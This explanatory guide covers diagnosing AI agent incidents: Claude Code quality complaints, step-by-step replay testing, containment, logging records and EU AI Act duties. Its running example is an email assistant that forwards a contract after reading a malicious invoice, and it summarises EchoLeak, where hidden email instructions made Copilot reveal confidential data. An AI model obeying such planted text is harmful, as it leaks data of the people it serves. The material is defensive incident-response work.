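InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes two further doubts raised on Reddit. Users said Claude Code passed some tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, a complaint Anthropic's account doesn't mention. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats this user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround also told Claude to reread its sources, which could have helped on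 its own.

Outside measurements don't establish how bad the decline was. Nolan quotes the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives no details of the method. Another security company, Veracode, found vulnerabilities in 52 percent of the coding tasks done by Opus 4.7 and 51 percent of those done by the older Opus 4.1. These figures are nearly the same, and they compare two models rather than one model before and after a change.

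The table sets the three investigations side by side.

| | Claude, August–September 2025 | Codex, October 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users said | Answers had got worse, though many people saw no problem | Codex had got worse around the launch of a new model | Claude forgot things, ignored instructions and took shortcuts |
| What the company found | Misrouted requests, corrupted output and a compiler bug | Weaker old hardware, repeated compaction, a sampling bug and more complex setups | Lower default effort, discarded reasoning and a length instruction |
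| Where the cause lay | Serving stack | Serving stack, context and changed use; later also the tools' environment | Settings and context |
| How long it took | Six weeks from the first bug to the fix on most platforms | One week of searching; the missed fault lasted from October 1 to January 9 | Nearly seven weeks from the first change to the last fix |
| Why tests missed it | Few requests affected at first, noisy evaluations, and recovery from single mistakes | Staff and test machines didn't reproduce some customers' conditions | Fresh sessions, different internal versions and too narrow a set of evaluations |
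| What is still in doubt | Whether the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4 | How much of the decline the small faults explain | What caused the decline that users' logs show in February |

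## In what order should an operator test the explanations?

An operator should start with the checks that take little effort or will soon be impossible, and leave those that take the most effort until last. In this order, the operator should save the full context, replay the case unchanged, try a clean session, compare harness versions, run a fixed set of prompts and compare the results with their baseline, and remove parts of the context. If the agent may be obeying an attacker, the operator should stop it before doing any of this. If the old model is still available, 160 replays can often show whether the update, the context or the two together changed the agent's behaviour.

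### Contain the agent before diagnosing it

A hijacked email assistant can send more contracts while its operator is still counting replays. *AIR* (2026) describes an incident-response system for coding, computer-use and embodied agents. The system detects an incident, contains it, repairs the damage and then writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In some test incidents the repair stage didn't apply because nobody could undo the act, and nobody can undo sending a contract to a stranger either.

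To contain the email assistant, the operator disconnects the mail tool, revokes the assistant's access keys, stops scheduled runs and blocks new entries in its memory. The operator can do all of this without knowing the cause, and if the suspicion is wrong, the company's mail has gone unsorted for a few hours.

It's safer to cut off the agent's tools, then copy the mailbox, the memory store and the logs before cleaning anything up. An operator who deletes the suspicious invoice first can no longer replay the case with it, and the memory system may already have saved its message elsewhere. The replays can run on the copy with a fake mail tool.

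### Six steps, from cheap to expensive

| Step | Cost | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the context, versions and tool states | Minutes now, often impossible later | Usually nothing yet, though the logged model name can expose a switch to another model |
| 2. Replay the case unchanged, at least 40 times | 40 model calls, if each replay stops after one decision | A rare draw, if the agent often repeats the act |
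| 3. Make the same request in clean sessions | A few dozen runs and little preparation | History, memory and customisations as necessary causes, if the act continues |
| 4. Read the changelogs and run the old harness | An hour or two, plus more replays | The harness update, if both versions behave alike |
| 5. Run fixed prompts against their baseline | Cents for one-token prompts, hundreds of runs for a full regression suite | A large change in the weights or serving stack, if the answers match |
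| 6. Remove parts of the context | 620 runs for 30 parts at 20 replays each | A part whose removal changes nothing, unless another part has the same effect |

The unchanged replay comes early because its result determines how many sessions the later tests need. If the assistant forwards the contract in 45 percent of replays, and a clean context makes no difference, five clean sessions in a row would pass without a forward only about 5 percent of the time. If it forwards the contract in 5 percent of replays, the operator needs 59 clean sessions to reach the same level. An operator who skips the replays and runs a single clean session learns almost nothing if the assistant doesn't forward the contract.

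Starting a clean session tests many possible causes at once. According to Anthropic, the command `claude --safe-mode` starts a Claude Code session without the user's plugins, skills or CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. If the problem disappears, the operator can use commands such as `/context` to see what the harness normally loads. Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* explains that when Claude ignores an instruction, the file containing it usually didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place or was overridden by another file.

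A clean session may also reach a different server, as some users did during the 2025 routing fault. The operator can check for this by replaying the recorded context in a new session. If the problem returns, a faulty server is a less likely explanation.

Reading a changelog takes less effort than running any test, but there may be a lot to read. Anthropic listed Claude Code changes on seven days between October 30 and November 10, 2026. Since November 4, Claude can lose its earlier reasoning when a user resumes a conversation that began on certain older versions. Since November 9, notifications about background commands longer than 1,000 characters have shown Claude only the start and end of the command. Both changes alter the context but leave the model unchanged.

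Two people with the same version of Claude Code can have different features switched on, because it fetches feature flags from a server. The November 6 release added a setting that stops the fetching, so that every flag keeps its built-in value. An operator comparing two versions should use this setting in both, if both support it, and run them with the same model snapshot.

Product updates often change several things at once. When Opus 4.7 came out, Claude Code automatically moved users who had never chosen an effort level to "xhigh", according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. The instruction to write less arrived the same day, so an operator couldn't tell from the release date alone whether the weights, the effort setting or the prompt had changed the agent's behaviour.

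Running fixed prompts comes fifth because the results need a baseline from before the change, and many teams won't have one. Teams that do should keep it in their own files, because a hosted tool can be shut down. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard, where customers could run such tests, and told them to move to another tool.

Removing parts of the context comes last because it's the most expensive step and may be unnecessary. If the assistant forwards contracts just as often in clean sessions, searching its old history for the sentence that caused the change is probably a waste of money.

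The order should change when the circumstances point strongly to one cause. If dozens of unrelated customers report the same fault on the same morning, the operator should go straight to the changelogs and fixed prompts, because those customers are unlikely to have all received the same malicious email.

### Old or current model, clean or recorded context

Suppose the company moved its email assistant to a newer model the week before the contract went out, and the assistant read a suspicious invoice on the morning it was sent. The operator can test both explanations together by replaying the request on the old snapshot and the current model, 40 times each with the recorded context and 40 times each with a clean one. The clean context keeps the request and the contract but replaces the outside mail and stored memories with harmless text of similar length.

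The harness and the fake mail tool have to be the same in all four cells, and the replays should alternate between the cells. Some settings, such as temperature, are harder to match. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the newest version of its API no longer accepts a temperature. Earlier API versions still accept one for older models, but return an error if a customer sets anything other than the default on Claude 4.7 or later. If the old snapshot ran at 0.2, the operator should replay it at the default temperature, since otherwise the comparison would change both the model and the temperature.

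Recorded reasoning can cause a similar problem, because an API may drop one model's reasoning when another model receives the conversation. Removing the reasoning from all four cells makes the comparison fair, but the replay then differs from the original incident. A separate batch with the reasoning left in will show whether removing it affects the agent's behaviour.

The counts below are invented. They show how many of 40 replays end with the assistant forwarding the contract.

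| Model and context | Context alone | Update alone | Update made the text effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot, clean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old snapshot, recorded | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Current model, clean | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Current model, recorded | 18 | 16 | 17 |

In the "context alone" column, the invoice or something else in the recorded text causes either model to forward contracts. Returning to the old snapshot would not stop the forwarding, even though it began soon after the update. In the "update alone" column, the current model forwards contracts whatever it has read, so deleting the invoice would not help either.

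In the last column, the old snapshot almost always ignored the text, but the current model often obeys it. In that case, the model update and the text jointly caused the increase in forwards, which became common only when both were present. The operator could stop most of them by restoring the old snapshot or removing the text.

The size of this combined effect is the difference between two differences:

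$$I = (p_{\text{new, recorded}} - p_{\text{new, clean}}) - (p_{\text{old, recorded}} - p_{\text{old, clean}})$$

Each $p$ is the share of replays with a forward. The result is 0 for the first column, 5 percentage points for the second and 40 for the third. The third result has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 56 points, although this approximation is poor when counts are close to zero. The second result has a margin of error of 22 points, so a test with 40 replays per cell can easily miss a moderate combined effect.

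Percentage points can also exaggerate how much more susceptible the new model is. As in the refund example, the same sentence adds far more points to the rate of a fairly common action than to that of a very rare one. If the update made forwarding more likely in general, the same invoice would therefore appear to have a larger effect. The third column can't rule this out, because seeing no forwards in 40 clean replays is consistent with a true rate of up to 7 percent. This makes little difference to the operator, since the current model still forwards the contract far more often when it has read the text.

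If every cell contains two or three forwards, neither the update nor the text explains much, and the assistant was probably always liable to do this. If no cell contains any, the operator should look at the mail tool and at whatever the saved context left out.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also treat an incident as a chain of causes. In their prompt injection example, weak input filtering is a "system factor" and the malicious web page is a "contextual factor". They accept that the two can overlap, and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a fix. For the email assistant, the company can remove this invoice today, but other attackers will send similar ones, so a lasting fix needs a model, filter or permission that can handle those too.

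### When the old snapshot is gone

The comparison depends on being able to run the old model. Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, have failed on Anthropic's own platforms since November 30, 2026. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the cloud services they manage themselves, so Anthropic advises customers to check those dates separately. A snapshot may still be available there, though on a different serving stack. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model shuts down.

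If neither works, old logs can still fill one of the two missing cells. If they show no wrongful forwards across 1,200 ordinary emails, the old snapshot's rate on such mail was probably below 0.25 percent. The operator can then replay a sample of the same contexts on the current model. A clearly higher rate would point to the update, provided the harness and settings haven't changed.

The old logs can't show what the old snapshot would have done with Monday's invoice. That result is the only cell in the table of invented counts that clearly separates "context alone" from "update made the text effective". Without it, the operator can still prove that the text causes forwards now, but not that the old model would have ignored it.

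Several kinds of indirect evidence help a little:

- **Similar text in old logs.** If the old snapshot read 30 comparable invoices and obeyed none, its rate on such text was probably below 10 percent. The new invoice may be more persuasive than those were.
- **A frozen reference.** An open-weight model on the operator's own machine can show whether the test setup has changed. It can also show that the invoice is able to steer a model, but the old snapshot may have been more or less susceptible.
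- **Timing across users.** Suppose the same invoice reached 25 assistants before the update and 25 after it, and only the second group forwarded anything. That would favour a combined effect, unless the two groups also differed in their instructions or memories.

Timing is harder to interpret when a provider releases changes in stages. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that its three Claude Code changes had each reached a different share of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, so an operator looking for one abrupt change in the logs would not have found it.

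With results for all four cells, the operator can report that the update raised the forwarding rate on this text from 1 in 40 to 17 in 40. If the old snapshot is no longer available, the operator can report only that the text causes forwards now and that the old logs contain no earlier case. That is enough to justify removing the text, but not to blame the provider.

### An act that never recurs

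Suppose the assistant forwarded one contract, but doesn't forward it in any of 300 replays of the same context. The rate of forwarding in that context is then probably below 1 percent under current conditions. The original forward may have been chance, but it could also have been caused by something the replays didn't reproduce, such as a server fault that lasted an hour or a memory or tool result missing from the log.

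Chance is still a reasonable explanation if the agent is busy. An agent that handles 5,000 emails a month and wrongly forwards only one in 10,000 would make that mistake about every two months. An operator would need about 30,000 replays without a wrongful forward to rule out that rate. Only an operator who ran the model with repeatable serving, and saved the seed and the exact input, might be able to reproduce the original output.

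An operator can learn more from the details of a single act than from how often it happens. If the contract went to an address that appears only in the invoice, the address almost certainly came from the invoice, because a model is very unlikely to invent the same one. The operator can conclude this without reproducing the act. But the agent's decision to send anything at all could have had another cause.

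An operator can also be sure of some contributing causes without knowing what triggered the act. The assistant could send attachments to strangers without approval, and if it had lacked that permission, the contract would have stayed inside the company. The operator can require approval before the diagnosis is finished, because doing so prevents a repeat whether the trigger was chance, an update or planted text.

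*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) defines single-incident causal analysis as reconstructing what happened and why, including the technical, organisational and contextual factors. It describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". For the one-off forward, an operator can often establish what happened and identify the missing approval step, while recording the trigger as unknown. That record will be more useful than a confident guess if a second case appears months later.

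### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Ezell and colleagues match each possible cause of an incident with the information needed to test it. They divide the records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Applied to the email assistant, the main items would answer these questions:

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| System prompt, user's messages, retrieved memories and tool results | What did the assistant read? |
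| Reasoning traces, replies and tool calls | At which step did the run head towards a forward? |
| Exact model and system version, temperature and random seed | Can anyone run the same system again? |
| Inputs and outputs of filters, parsers and other harness parts | Did other software change the text or the action? |
| Change logs for the model and harness | What was new that week? |
| Tool versions, errors and states before, during and after the act | Did the mail tool do what the assistant asked? |

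The operator should also record the feature flags, the time of each run and any approvals by people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs miss failures of delegation and oversight in work that people and AI share. If an employee clicked "approve" on the forward, a log of model calls alone would make the assistant seem to have acted by itself.

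These records contain private mail, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators. An operator can't count on the provider having a copy. According to the same paper, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing unless the law required it.

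EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how missing records can leave the cause of a failure unknown. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability. The public advisories describe the attack but not why the model complied. It may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the history of Copilot's defences to diagnose the failure and judge the fix.

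### What providers disclosed in late 2026

Providers tell customers a good deal about which models they offer and when they will withdraw them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, will retire on January 22, 2027. According to an Anthropic help page, the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, but it may give only about two weeks for preview models. Safety or legal concerns can shorten this notice. GPT-5 and o3 were due to shut down on December 11, 2026, six months after the notice. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, and its page doesn't explain why.

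OpenAI also advises customers to run the same representative requests on the old model and its replacement before switching. The operator should fill in the old snapshot's half of the four-cell comparison at that point, using both ordinary contexts and known attacks. A program can look up a model's retirement date in the API's `shutdown_date` field and start these runs automatically.

Records of work done on a provider's servers are also improving. In October 2026, OpenAI added a way to retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn of an agent in its Agents API, which was still in public beta. An operator can now save the record of an incident without downloading the whole session.

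Companies disclose much less about changes that leave a model's name the same than about retirements. Published system prompts and changelogs cover some of these changes, but neither company's retirement policy promises notice of them. An operator can therefore plan for a retirement, but still needs to run a fixed set of prompts to notice an unannounced update.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these records, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires these systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have a similar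 duty.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set new dates, and came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

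An assistant that only sorts company mail would usually fall outside the high-risk class. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list the full context, the model snapshot or the seed among the things to record. It sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. So a company could comply and still be unable to replay an incident.

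The Act also requires containment in some cases, even if the organisation hasn't established the cause. According to the European Commission's page, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when used as instructed must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

Logs kept for six months can still exist after the model that produced them is no longer available. If a company discovers in January 2027 that an agent running on Sonnet 4.5 leaked a file in October 2026, it may still have all the prompts, but it will no longer be able to replay them on that model through Anthropic's API.
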